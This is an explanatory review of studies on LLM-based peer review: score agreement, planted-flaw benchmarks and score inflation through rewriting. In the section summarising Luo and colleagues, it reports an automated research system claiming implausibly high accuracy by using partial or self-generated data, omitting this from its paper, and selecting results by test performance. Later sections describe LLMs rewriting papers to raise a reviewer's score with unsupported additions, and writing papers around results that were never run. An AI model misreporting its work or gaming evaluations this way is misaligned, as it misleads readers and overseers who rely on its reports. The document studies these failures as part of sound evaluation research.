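LLM reviewers built on 2026 models agree with conference decisions more closely. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) tests AIPR, a manuscript-review product that Georgantas is affiliated with. AIPR rates five aspects of a paper from 0 to 100 and takes a weighted average. Georgantas registered the hypotheses before comparing any scores with decisions. The test used 300 submissions to ICLR 2026: 150 rejects, 100 posters (ordinary accepted papers) and 50 orals (the few accepted papers chosen for talks).

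Running on GPT-5.4-mini, AIPR had an AUC of 0.82, and its scores correlated at 0.52 with the average human rating. ICLR had rejected 90% of the papers in the lowest-scoring fifth and 18% of those in the highest. With the larger GPT-5.4, on 100 of the papers, the AUC was 0.87 and the correlation was 0.60. The sample probably makes the task easier than usual, because orals make up a sixth of it but less than 2% of real submissions.

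Georgantas also tested GPT-5.4 with a one-paragraph prompt asking how good the paper was, without AIPR's long instructions or its second pass with a literature search. This simple prompt reached an AUC of 0.80, which was 0.07 below AIPR's. The difference was not significant (p = 0.09), and the study could only reliably detect gaps of about 0.10 or more, so Georgantas claims neither that AIPR is better nor that the two are equivalent. Georgantas concludes that most of the score's validity comes from the underlying model, and that AIPR mainly makes the score more stable. Across repeated runs on the same paper, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.7 points with AIPR and 2.8 with the simple prompt.

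Telling good papers from very good ones seems harder. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) matched 100 orals from ICLR 2026 by topic with 100 posters and 100 rejected papers. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each reviewed every paper with the same instructions.

| Median rating | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
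| Human reviewers | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones, but none rated orals significantly higher than posters. Human ratings did separate orals from posters, but the conference uses those ratings to choose the orals, so the comparison favours people. Gemini's median rating was two points higher than the other models' in every category, so a study that switched from GPT-5.4 to Gemini halfway through would show a jump in scores even if the papers hadn't changed.

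The least encouraging results come from ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a shared reviewing system for conferences on language technology. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had six models review 984 ARR submissions from 2024 and 2025, using five prompts. About a third of the submissions had been rejected. ARR scores run from 1 to 5 in half-point steps.

Averaged over the prompts, the correlation between LLM and human scores ranged from 0.17 for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.28 for Qwen3.6-35B. With the best prompt for each model, it ranged from 0.29 to 0.39, higher than the 0.26 correlation between two human reviewers of the same paper. However, this comparison favors the LLMs because Hatzel and colleagues matched each LLM score with whichever human score was closest.

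They also tried a baseline that gives every paper a 2.5, which had an average error of 0.68 points. Every model had a larger average error across the prompts, and only two of the six beat the baseline with the prompt that gave them the highest correlation. Scores can rank papers fairly well and still have errors this large.

Agreement with human scores doesn't require much understanding of the research. In 2025, Hoepner and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict review scores from a numerical summary of each paper's title and abstract, without access to the experiments. It matched human scores better than the LLM reviewers they tested, though not as well as human reviewers match each other. In the ARR sample, rejected papers were also much shorter on average than accepted ones, so counting words would give some agreement with the decisions.

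The LLM reviewers in that 2025 comparison are now old, and newer ones might beat the small network. But the result shows that an LLM reviewer could agree with people just by picking up on topic, style and the strength of the claims. Tests with planted flaws can show whether it also notices problems in the research.

### Good reviews and accurate scores are different things

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, October 2026) makes the strongest claim so far for LLM reviewers. It uses 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on colleagues' drafts before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

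Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers twice, once with the instructions given to the human reviewers and once with a prompt written for the AI and web access. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the AI and human reviews and, according to Times Higher Education, rated the AI review better in every pair. Three former journal editors also compared 10 randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. King and Worthington report that the AI reviews contained no fabricated sources and about a third as many incorrect claims as the human ones. They had expected the AI reviews to be better only in some areas.

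An AI judge may favour writing that resembles its own. King and Worthington tested for this by having the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. The editors provide a check that doesn't depend on an AI judge, but only on 10 papers. Earlier comparisons with older models had mixed results. King and Worthington cite one on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, where human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's, and another on 40 cardiology manuscripts, where editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, calls their paper provocative but thinks it doesn't substantiate its headline claims.

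Even if the result holds, it is weak evidence about scores. rapidPeer instructs reviewers not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular standard, and the judges assessed how good each review was, not whether its verdict was right. A review can identify real weaknesses and still give the wrong score, because the score depends on how much each weakness matters. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether the papers improved after revision.

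Conversely, a reviewer could give accurate scores but useless comments. The project page for Carnegie Mellon University's Paper Reviewer tool criticizes earlier research on these grounds, calling agreement on scores and decisions a shallow proxy for useful criticism. Its developers had scientists judge each comment separately. This is the right test for a tool that helps authors, but measuring progress in automated research depends on the scores.

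### How consistent are human reviewers?

Human verdicts are noisy, so even a perfect reviewer would often disagree with them. In the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, two committees reviewed the same 764 papers and disagreed on 203 of them, or 27%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rates would have disagreed on about 39%, so the committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. The second committee rejected just over half of the papers that the first accepted.

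NeurIPS ran a similar experiment in 2014, and the committees again disagreed on about a quarter of the papers (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *APRES*). Georgantas concludes from the two experiments that peer review reliably rejects weak papers but is poor at ranking strong ones. The ARR data fit this conclusion. The correlation between two reviewers was 0.41 for rejected papers and 0.21 for accepted ones, although the first figure comes from only 26 papers. This is somewhat reassuring for studies of machine-written research, because most machine-written papers still score in the range where human reviewers agree more.

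Estimates of the correlation between two human reviewers vary a lot. Hatzel and colleagues estimate it at 0.26, and they quote 0.14 from one earlier study and 0.55 from another, which adjusted for some reviewers being harsher than others.

### Correcting for noise

Random noise in either set of scores lowers the correlation between them. If $rel_x$ and $rel_y$ are the reliabilities of the two sets, the standard correction for attenuation estimates what the correlation would be without the noise:

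$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{rel_x \, rel_y}}$$

In the earlier figures from Huang and Zhou, the average of five LLM scores has a correlation of 0.482 with the average human score, and the reliabilities are about 0.78 and 0.663. If both reliabilities hold for the same sample, correcting for them gives a correlation of 0.482 / √(0.78 × 0.663) = 0.67. This estimates how well the LLM, averaged over many runs, would agree with a very large panel of human reviewers.

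The formula also explains how an LLM can agree with people more than they agree with each other. At ARR, a single human review has a reliability of about 0.26, so its correlation with a very large panel's verdict is at most about √0.26 = 0.51. The correlation between two human reviews is lower, at about 0.26, because both are noisy. An LLM that gives nearly the same score every time adds much less noise, so its correlation with a single human review could be higher than 0.26 even if it predicted the panel's verdict only slightly better than one human reviewer does.

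The corrected correlation is only as accurate as the reliability estimates used to compute it. Suppose an LLM's scores have a reliability of 0.78 and a correlation of 0.3 with single human reviews. The corrected correlation is 0.46 if the reliability of a human review is 0.55, but 0.91 if it is 0.14. Both of these human reliabilities are within the range of published estimates, so the same observed correlation could mean modest or almost perfect agreement.

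More importantly, the correction removes only random noise. If human reviewers and LLMs share a bias, such as overrating polished prose, the formula counts it as true agreement. "True" here means agreement with a large panel's opinion, which may be wrong about the research. The correction also can't reveal differential bias, because a single correlation across all papers would hide it.

### Do review scores predict anything?

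One way to test human judgement without asking more reviewers is to look at what happens to papers later, usually by counting citations. Hoepner and colleagues found a weak overall correlation of 0.193 between review scores and citation rates. Within single conferences it was lower still, at 0.09 to 0.10 for NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023 and 0.12 to 0.19 for ICLR from 2018 to 2023. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1% of the variation.

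These figures probably understate how much reviewers know. They cover only accepted papers with at least one citation, so they leave out rejected papers, the part of the scale where reviewers agree most. Popular fields also collect more citations regardless of quality. Hoepner and colleagues found that when they split ICLR 2023 by field, the correlation got stronger in some fields and disappeared in others.

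LLMs may predict citations better than human review scores do. Zhao and colleagues built a system in which one LLM proposes a list of review criteria, another scores papers on them, and a statistical model uses the scores to predict citations a year after publication. The system then revises the criteria and tries again. On papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, the final criteria gave an average error 19.6% lower than the best alternative method, and the alternatives included human review scores.

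This doesn't show that the LLM judges quality better than people. Zhao and colleagues point out that authors can inflate citation counts, and cite earlier findings that more readable papers tend to have more impact. In Hoepner and colleagues' data, clarity was among the aspects most strongly related to the overall review score. Citations and review scores could therefore both reflect how well a paper is written, and if they do, checking one against the other wouldn't reveal it.

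Biologists often use a journal's rank as a rough guide to the quality of the papers it publishes. The Scientist describes a test that compared journal rank with the QED Score, an LLM-based rating for biology preprints. Among almost 3,000 preprints that journals later published, those with higher scores tended to appear in higher-ranking journals. The developers then picked pairs of papers where the two measures conflicted and asked experts which paper was better, telling them not to check where the papers had appeared. The experts agreed with the QED Score 75% of the time.

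The result comes from the developers' own white paper, and the pairs were chosen to be extreme cases. Still, it suggests that some of an LLM reviewer's apparent errors are errors in the human judgments used to test it. If so, tests based on conference decisions underrate the LLM, because they count every disagreement against it. Pedro Beltrao, a biologist at ETH Zürich who was not involved in the work, thought the score probably captured only one dimension of a paper's value.

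## Can LLM reviewers tell sound research from flawed research?

Researchers can test an LLM reviewer by adding one flaw to a sound paper and checking whether the reviewer prefers the original. This provides a ground truth, which new papers otherwise lack, without relying on a conference's decision. The original can be imperfect, as long as the edit makes it worse. For example, if an experiment tunes its settings on a separate validation set, changing the text to say that it tunes them on the test set makes the reported accuracy misleading, whatever the other merits of the design.

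### Two proposals, one flaw

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, used this method to build 1,858 pairs of experiment proposals. The proposals come from 981 papers that NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML (another large machine learning conference) selected for talks or spotlights between 2024 and 2026. LLMs, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, built the pairs in four steps:

- List the facts of one important experiment in the paper, such as its data, controls and metrics, and mark anything the paper leaves out as unspecified.
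- Turn the list into a proposal. Several independent LLM checkers vote on whether the list matches the paper and the proposal matches the list.
- Plan a flaw, then edit the proposal to include it.
- Check the pair. The edit has to change the experiment that someone would actually run, the flaw has to be detectable without the paper, and odd wording must not give it away.

The median proposal is about 1,050 words, and the median edit changes 2% of the text, or roughly 20 words. In the most common kind of flaw (20.5% of pairs), a second factor changes along with the one under test, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the result. Other edits give one method more tuning than the methods it is compared with, or use a metric that doesn't match the claim.

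Ebadian and colleagues then removed pairs that a panel of models had solved. This keeps the benchmark difficult, but the results aren't error rates on ordinary papers. A reviewer that fails on 30% of these pairs would fail on a smaller share if the easy ones were still included. But the test is easier than real reviewing in one way, because the reviewer sees a nearly identical sound version next to the flawed one.

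LLMs designed the flaws, so some may not be real. As a check, 92 people with graduate training in machine learning judged 210 pairs, one person per pair, and called 166 (79%) valid. The sample deliberately included many pairs that the strongest models had failed, and adjusting for this raises the estimate for the whole benchmark to 86% (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%). For most of the rejected pairs, they agreed that the edit changed the method but not that it made the experiment clearly worse. A reviewer that got every valid pair right and guessed on the rest would therefore score about 90%.

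Before learning which version was the original, the validators also chose the one they thought was sounder. They picked the original in 59% of pairs and the flawed version in 35%, and were undecided on the rest. Ebadian and colleagues warn against treating this as a measure of human performance, partly because hard pairs were overrepresented. Still, the validators made these choices with the differences highlighted, so the flaws don't seem obvious to people either.

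### Why the reviewer has to choose twice

LLM judges sometimes choose an option because of where it appears in the prompt. Each model therefore judges every pair twice, once with the original first and once with it second, and gets credit only for choosing the original both times. Random guessing earns credit 25% of the time (½ × ½). A model that always chose the first proposal would be right in half of the comparisons but get no credit.

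| Reviewing model | Pairs right in both orders |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (average) | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.9% |

Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered. It declined to answer some pairs, and counting those as errors lowers its score to 73.5%. Some of the benchmark's developers work at Anthropic, whose models lead the ranking.

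Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of individual comparisons but got only 43% of pairs right in both orders. Its preference changed with the order on 47% of pairs, compared with 33% for the older Opus 4.5 and 14% for GPT-5.5. So a newer reviewer isn't always more consistent, although Opus 4.6 also wrote the flaws, which may have affected its result.

When a model was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the original first. Most of these correct answers came from finding the flaw rather than guessing. Ebadian and colleagues had a second LLM compare the reasoning behind them with the planted flaw, and Opus 4.6 had identified the flaw in 92% of cases, even though it chose the flawed proposal when the order changed.

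### Mistaking detail and convention for soundness

When models choose the flawed proposal, their reasoning often identifies the flaw and then excuses it. In one case, a model recognized that a proposal's captions leaked information to the system under test, but still chose that proposal because the leak was disclosed and the other proposal left the procedure unspecified. Another model treated agreement with common practice in the field as evidence that a design was sound. Models also repeated a flawed proposal's own justification, or misquoted the original paper while claiming to remember it.

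Ebadian and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hints on 896 pairs of designs that at least one of three strong models had failed. Telling the models that one of the two designs contained a flaw raised their accuracy, and naming the type of flaw produced the largest further gain. This suggests that the models have often learned the relevant principle but give it too little weight when asked only which design is sounder. The questions on a conference review form are similarly open.

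### More reasoning helps, but scoring one proposal at a time is harder

Ebadian and colleagues also varied how long the reviewing models could reason, using 1,000 of the pairs. Every model became more accurate with more reasoning, though the gains shrank at the high end. Extra reasoning didn't make up for a weaker model. Opus 5 on its lowest setting matched or beat most other models on their best settings.

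However, trend studies don't show the reviewer two versions of the same work. The Automated Reviewer, for instance, scores one paper at a time. To test this kind of scoring, Ebadian and colleagues had each model rate proposals individually for soundness from 0 to 100, three times each. A model succeeded on a pair if it gave the original a higher average score than the other version. Ties counted as half, so chance is 50%.

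Every model did worse when scoring proposals one at a time than in individual side-by-side comparisons, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Opus 5 was still the best at 68.8%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.6%. In a side-by-side comparison, the model can find the flaw by looking at where the texts differ, and it only has to decide which version is better. With a single proposal, it has to find the flaw among a thousand words and decide how many points to take off. Rewriting the prompt didn't eliminate the difference.

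Newer reviewers also seem to have improved less at scoring than at comparing. Opus 4.6 had the smallest drop, which puts its accuracy with single proposals at about 62%. Opus 5 beats it by at least 20 points in individual comparisons but by only about 7 points in this test.

An accuracy of 68.8% has some use for measuring a trend, because random errors cancel out when a study averages over many papers. But the best model tested gets about three in ten comparisons wrong, so a higher score for one paper is weak evidence that its methods are sounder.

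### Errors in whole papers

Full papers are longer than these proposals and also contain results, proofs and citations. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to insert errors into papers from ICML 2025. The models listed each paper's main claims and rewrote passages so that one claim no longer held. The model that inserted an error then tried to find it, and the benchmark dropped the errors it found. After this and other filters, only 5% of GPT-5's errors and 32% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's remained.

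The final benchmark has 713 pairs, each made up of a paper and an error planted in it. A reviewing model can list up to ten suspicious passages, with the most serious first. GPT-5 did best of the five models tested, but it listed the planted error only 39.1% of the time and ranked it first only 9% of the time. The models were told to look for errors. Xi and colleagues cite an earlier test on 13 papers in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked for a general review and did better when told to look for them.

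Detection rates are higher in tests that don't filter out easy errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from typos to an abstract that contradicts the rest of the paper. The table shows the share of errors each model found when given a one-sentence request for a referee report and when given 978 lines of instructions.

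| Reviewing model | Short prompt, astrophysics | Short prompt, machine learning | Long prompt, astrophysics | Long prompt, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 63.9% | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 43.9% | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 11.1% | 37.3% | 51.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro came second in Tampered ML's single-proposal test but found few errors here with the short prompt, so its results in one kind of test don't predict those in the other. It may be better at judging a design than at listing everything wrong with a manuscript.

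Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the reviewers on clean copies of the papers to count false alarms. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the reported problems were clearly false. Mathematical objections were much less reliable, and 67% of those about the machine learning papers were false.

Two small specialised reviewers found almost none of the errors in the machine learning papers. OpenReviewer-8B, which its developers trained on about 79,000 ICLR and NeurIPS reviews, found 1.7%, so learning to write reviews like people's evidently doesn't teach a model to check a paper. The detector from PaperAudit-Bench, another benchmark of errors planted in machine learning papers, found 2.8%. It runs on an open model with only 14 billion parameters, so this is little evidence of how larger models would do on PaperAudit-Bench itself.

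*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a similar effort with ten psychology papers. Current models found the first set of errors so easily that the benchmark was useless, and making it harder required deleting important text as well as inserting mistakes. Different models tended to catch different errors, so merging reviews from several models should find more errors than the Automated Reviewer's method of merging five reviews from the same model.

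### Does a flaw lower the score?

A reviewer can find an error without marking the paper down for it. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether flaws change the review as a whole. They used an LLM to produce 391 flawed versions of 133 accepted papers. Some edits presented a correlation as a cause, and others claimed an improvement that the experiments didn't support. One changed a result from 0.907 to 0.807, so it no longer fit the conclusion. For comparison, they made 540 versions with harmless edits, such as British spelling or tables moved to the end.

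A dozen automatic reviewers then assessed the originals and the edited versions. The flawed papers should have received lower scores, harsher comments and more discussion of soundness. No reviewer responded significantly differently to the flawed papers than to the papers with harmless edits on any of the three measures.

The difference was not significant, and the analysis is unlikely to have missed a large one. Dycke and Gurevych ran the same analysis on artificial reviews that mentioned each flaw and gave a lower score. For those reviews, the gap between flawed and harmless edits, averaged over the three measures, was 1.7 times the usual variation, compared with at most 0.13 times for any real reviewer.

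The test has other limits. It used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, and it had no human reviewers for comparison. People might overlook some of the edits, such as a claim to outperform "all existing models" when the paper had compared only some. Newer models do seem to react to flaws, since in Tampered ML, Opus 5 scored the sound proposal above the flawed one more often than chance. But the scores in the release-date and compute plots came from o4-mini, which neither test included.

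### Errors that authors have admitted

Planted errors may differ from the ones scientists make. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, therefore built SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. Of these errors, 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions.

The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors on average. Over four attempts, it found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images, which make up 27 of the 91 errors. A reviewer that reads only extracted text, like the Automated Reviewer, could not find those.

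Only 6.1% of the problems that o3 reported matched an error listed in SPOT. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that SPOT counts every unlisted finding as false, so this figure isn't the share of o3's criticisms that were true. Son and colleagues, however, think the list is very unlikely to be missing real errors. All the models they tested date from early 2025 or before, so 2026 models may do better.

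### Faults that the finished paper hides

Sometimes a paper doesn't contain the evidence of its flaw. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. The study used an invented task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems couldn't rely on results they had seen in training.

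In one experiment, researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so even a program that knew the correct labeling rule would score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist reported at least 97% in 4 of 20 runs. It had used only part of the data or generated its own, rather than training on the test data, and the finished paper sometimes omitted this.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues tested how the systems choose which result to develop or report. They gave The AI Scientist's selection step five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. It chose the best one 82% of the time and never chose the worst. When they reversed only the test results, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result, the system chose that candidate 49% of the time. Choosing an experiment by its test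 result makes its performance look better than it would be on new data, and readers of the paper see only the chosen experiment.

Luo and colleagues tested whether an LLM reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four kinds of fault. Half of the cases for each kind contained the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
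|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting results by test performance | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The logs and code helped the model detect every kind of fault, though it still reported a fault in 30% of the clean cases. Some of the improvement comes from how the test was built. Luo and colleagues added some faults by hand, and they created cases of training on test data by altering the code and logs. If the paper itself didn't change, no reviewer could have found the fault by reading only the paper. A stronger model would therefore probably do better with the logs and code but might not do much better without them.

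The Automated Reviewer, like most human reviewers, can therefore judge only the experiment the paper describes, which may not be the one the system ran.

### Novelty and importance

None of these tests covers whether research is new or worth doing. Tampered ML instructed models to ignore novelty and significance when they scored single proposals. Zubeldia and colleagues left both out because novelty and significance generally lack a clear ground truth. Planting flaws doesn't provide one. Changing 20 words can make an experiment unsound, but it's hard to think of a similar edit that would make a finding less important without changing anything else. Xi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that LLM reviews concentrate on technical validity and tend to overlook novelty.

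This matters less for weak papers than for strong ones, because low scores on the NeurIPS form mostly reflect errors. These tests give some reason to think that a recent LLM reviewer can detect improvement among weak papers if the flaws are visible in the paper, but no reason to think it can reliably tell a 6 from an 8.

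## Can scores rise without the research getting better?

An LLM reviewer's score depends on how a paper is written as well as on the quality of its research. It may also depend on whether the reviewing model, or a closely related model, wrote the paper. If the writing style or the author model's relation to the reviewer changes between old and new author models, the average score can rise even though the research is no better.

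### Which errors cancel

Suppose an LLM reviewer's score for a paper is

$$S = aQ + bP + cK + d + e$$

Here $Q$ is research quality, $P$ is presentation, and $K$ is kinship, meaning how closely the reviewing model is related to the author model. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the number of points the score changes for each unit of $Q$, $P$ and $K$. The constant $d$ is the reviewer's general leniency, and $e$ is random noise. Real reviewers don't simply add these terms together, but the equation is good enough to show which errors distort a trend.

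Now take the average score of papers by a new author model and subtract the average for an old one. The constant is part of both averages, so it disappears. The noise shrinks towards zero as the number of papers grows. This leaves

$$\Delta S = a\,\Delta Q + b\,\Delta P + c\,\Delta K$$

where $\Delta$ means the new model's average minus the old one's. The first term is the progress a study is trying to measure, and the other two are differential bias.

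The constant error $d$ can be large without affecting a comparison. The AI Scientist (2024) counted only scores of 8 or more as acceptances when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the reviewer, because that model scored papers so generously. A stricter threshold corrects for this error in accept/reject decisions, and the error cancels in the difference between two averages. However, $d$ stays constant only as long as the reviewing model and its prompt stay the same.

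A bias that changes between the groups does affect the trend. Suppose $a$ = 0.5 and $b$ = 0.3, kinship doesn't change, and the new author model's papers are 0.2 points better as research and 1.5 points better in presentation. The average score rises by

$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 1.5 = 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55$$

Presentation accounts for 0.45 of the 0.55 rise in score, or about 80%. The same rise could also come from a quality gain of 1.1 with no change in presentation, or from a quality drop of 0.2 with a presentation gain of about 2.2. Scoring thousands more papers wouldn't distinguish these cases, because a larger sample reduces only the noise.

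In this model, testing a reviewer on human-written papers can also make it look better than it is. Suppose each extra point of research quality in those papers comes with an extra 0.8 points of presentation. The reviewer's score then rises by 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.74 for each point of quality, although only 0.5 of that is a response to the research. Someone who used 0.74 to interpret the 0.55 rise in score would conclude that quality had improved by 0.55 / 0.74 = 0.74 points, when the true gain was 0.2.

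### How much rewriting adds

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) measured how an LLM reviewer's scores change when a paper's text is rewritten without any new experiments. The reviewer first scored 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. A second LLM then received each paper with its review and rewrote the text to earn a higher score, at a cost of about 25 cents per paper. The reviewer then scored the new versions.

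They repeated this with two rewriting models, four sets of instructions and three reviewing models, 24 combinations in all. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and the gain was significant in nearly every combination. Some papers lost points, but more scores rose than fell with every reviewing model.

GPT-5.4, the newer of the two rewriting models, raised scores more than GPT-5.1 did with every reviewer and every set of instructions. This pattern would mislead a study of progress, because the newer model got higher scores for the same experiments.

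The LLM reviewers also gave much higher scores than the human reviewers, averaging 7.3 for the GPT reviewer and 6.1 for the Claude reviewer, compared with 4.3 for the humans. That gap would cancel out in comparisons between author models if it were the same for all of them, but the gain from rewriting would not cancel out if only the newer model wrote that well.

In a stricter test, Hatzel and colleagues had Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, review each of their 984 ARR submissions and edit it in response to the review, repeating this for ten rounds. Because scores vary from run to run, they also had the model review the unedited papers repeatedly as a control.

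| Edits allowed | Score fell | Score stayed the same | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| No explicit limit, instructions adapted from Baumann and colleagues | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| Anything, including invented results | 28% | 36% | 36% |

Cosmetic editing raised scores by a small but clear amount, on average about a fifth of the standard deviation of the changes. The effect was larger for papers the conference had rejected (0.32) than for accepted ones (0.13), which matters because most machine-written papers are weak. The adapted instructions had no significant effect at the strict threshold Hatzel and colleagues set (p < 0.001), although the result (p = 0.012) would be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Allowing the model to invent results raised scores no more than cosmetic editing did. The model mostly used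 this permission to add methodological detail, which Hatzel and colleagues suspect introduced contradictions.

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study of LLM reviewers, provides a third estimate. In the study, an LLM polished human-written papers one paragraph at a time, changing the phrasing but not the content. Once it had polished 40% of the text, the average score had risen from 5.69 to 5.94.

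The table compares these effects with differences that Yamada and colleagues found between papers by The AI Scientist. All scores use ten-point scales, but the reviewers and forms differ, so only the rough sizes are comparable.

| Comparison | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| Rewritten and original papers (Baumann and colleagues) | 0.45 |
| Polished and original papers (Li and colleagues) | 0.25 |
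| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o as author models, on three templates | 0.16, 0.29 and 0.73 |
| Budgets of 32 and 4 nodes | at most 0.8 |

Rewriting raises scores by 0.45 points, which is larger than two of the three score gaps between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The gain is smaller relative to the whole rise in scores across model release dates. Recent models' papers approach a score of about 4 on a scale that starts at 1, so the whole rise can't be much more than 3 points, and the gain from rewriting would be at least about 15% of it.

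The presentation effect in the release-date trend could be larger or smaller than 0.45. It could be smaller because the rewriting models had the reviewer's criticisms to work from, which an author model doesn't have when it writes a new paper. But the rewriting models started from papers by human researchers, and an early author model's prose may leave more room for improvement, which would make the effect larger. A single model may have written up all the template-free papers. If so, their presentation would have changed little, and the trend in their scores would be better evidence of improved research.

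### Is clear writing part of quality?

Reviewers arguably should reward clear writing, since conference review forms cover it and readers can't check or use a result they can't follow. Baumann and colleagues agree that AI can make papers more readable. They object to automatic rewriting because nobody checks the changes, which suit the reviewer's preferences and add no evidence.

Whether better presentation should count toward the score depends on what the score is for. If it is meant to measure how good the papers are, some of the gain from presentation should count. But Yamada and colleagues use the trend in scores to predict more capable automated research, and better prose about the same experiments is little evidence for that. A study can report better writing as real progress, as long as it doesn't call it an improvement in research.

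Some of the edits may also have gone beyond style. Hatzel and colleagues point out that the original instructions didn't limit the rewriting models to cosmetic changes and may have encouraged substantial ones. The rewritten papers contained more emphatic words, such as "strong" and "robust", but also more hedges, such as "may" and "typically". A hedge makes a paper sounder if it tones down a claim that the experiments didn't support. But Baumann and colleagues found that most of the more substantive edits added interpretations with no basis in the results.

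Li and colleagues offer some evidence that rewriting can fix real problems. They used the LLM's reviews to revise papers that had scored below 6, and average scores rose by 0.30 for LLM-written papers and 0.36 for human-written ones. For the LLM-written papers, human annotators then checked 174 criticisms that a change of text could address and found an improvement on 81 (47%). The score gains probably overstate the effect of the revisions, because papers chosen for low scores tend to score better the next time even without edits. Baumann and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing papers at random.

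So the 0.45 probably combines better explanations, a few real corrections, unsupported additions, and wording that appeals to LLM reviewers. Human reviews of both versions would help separate these, as Hatzel and colleagues suggest, although good prose may also sway human reviewers.

### High scores for invented results

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues compared 100 human-written ICLR submissions with 100 papers written by an LLM system on the same topics. The system searched the literature, chose an idea and designed experiments, but to save time it didn't run them. Instead, an LLM predicted the results, and the system wrote the paper as if those results were real.

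The LLM reviewer gave the LLM-written papers an average score of 6.21, compared with 5.94 for the human-written ones. It scored the LLM-written paper higher in 66% of pairs and the human-written paper higher in 26%. With an acceptance threshold of 6, it would have accepted 78% of the LLM-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones.

Li and colleagues had first tested this reviewer on 100 other ICLR submissions. Its scores had a 0.50 correlation with human scores, and it predicted about 74% of the decisions correctly. By the usual standards it was a reasonable reviewer, but that test included only papers written by people.

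The high scores don't prove that the reviewer was careless, because no reviewer could tell from the papers alone that the experiments had never been run. Comparing the scores with human judgements is more informative. In the 15 pairs where the scores most favoured the LLM-written paper, annotators preferred the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the LLM-written one 33.3%. These percentages are consistent with 17 and 10 out of 30 judgements, so the preference could be due to chance. These pairs were also the most extreme cases, where the LLM reviewer was most likely to be wrong. Still, if the score gaps had reflected quality, annotators should have clearly preferred the LLM-written papers.

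Models from the AI company DeepSeek wrote the papers, and one of those models also reviewed them. But the LLM-written papers also scored higher when GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 were the reviewers, so the scores seem more likely to reflect a general preference for the way LLMs write than a preference for DeepSeek's own output.

The study also suggests that a paper's topic may affect its score, which the simple model leaves out. Among the human-written papers, those with more words about problems such as bias, risk and attacks tended to score lower. A few stayed below the threshold after five rounds of revision, although ICLR's reviewers had given them middling scores and accepted one. If newer author models chose topics that involve fewer such problems, their scores could rise for that reason too.

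### Do models favour their own work?

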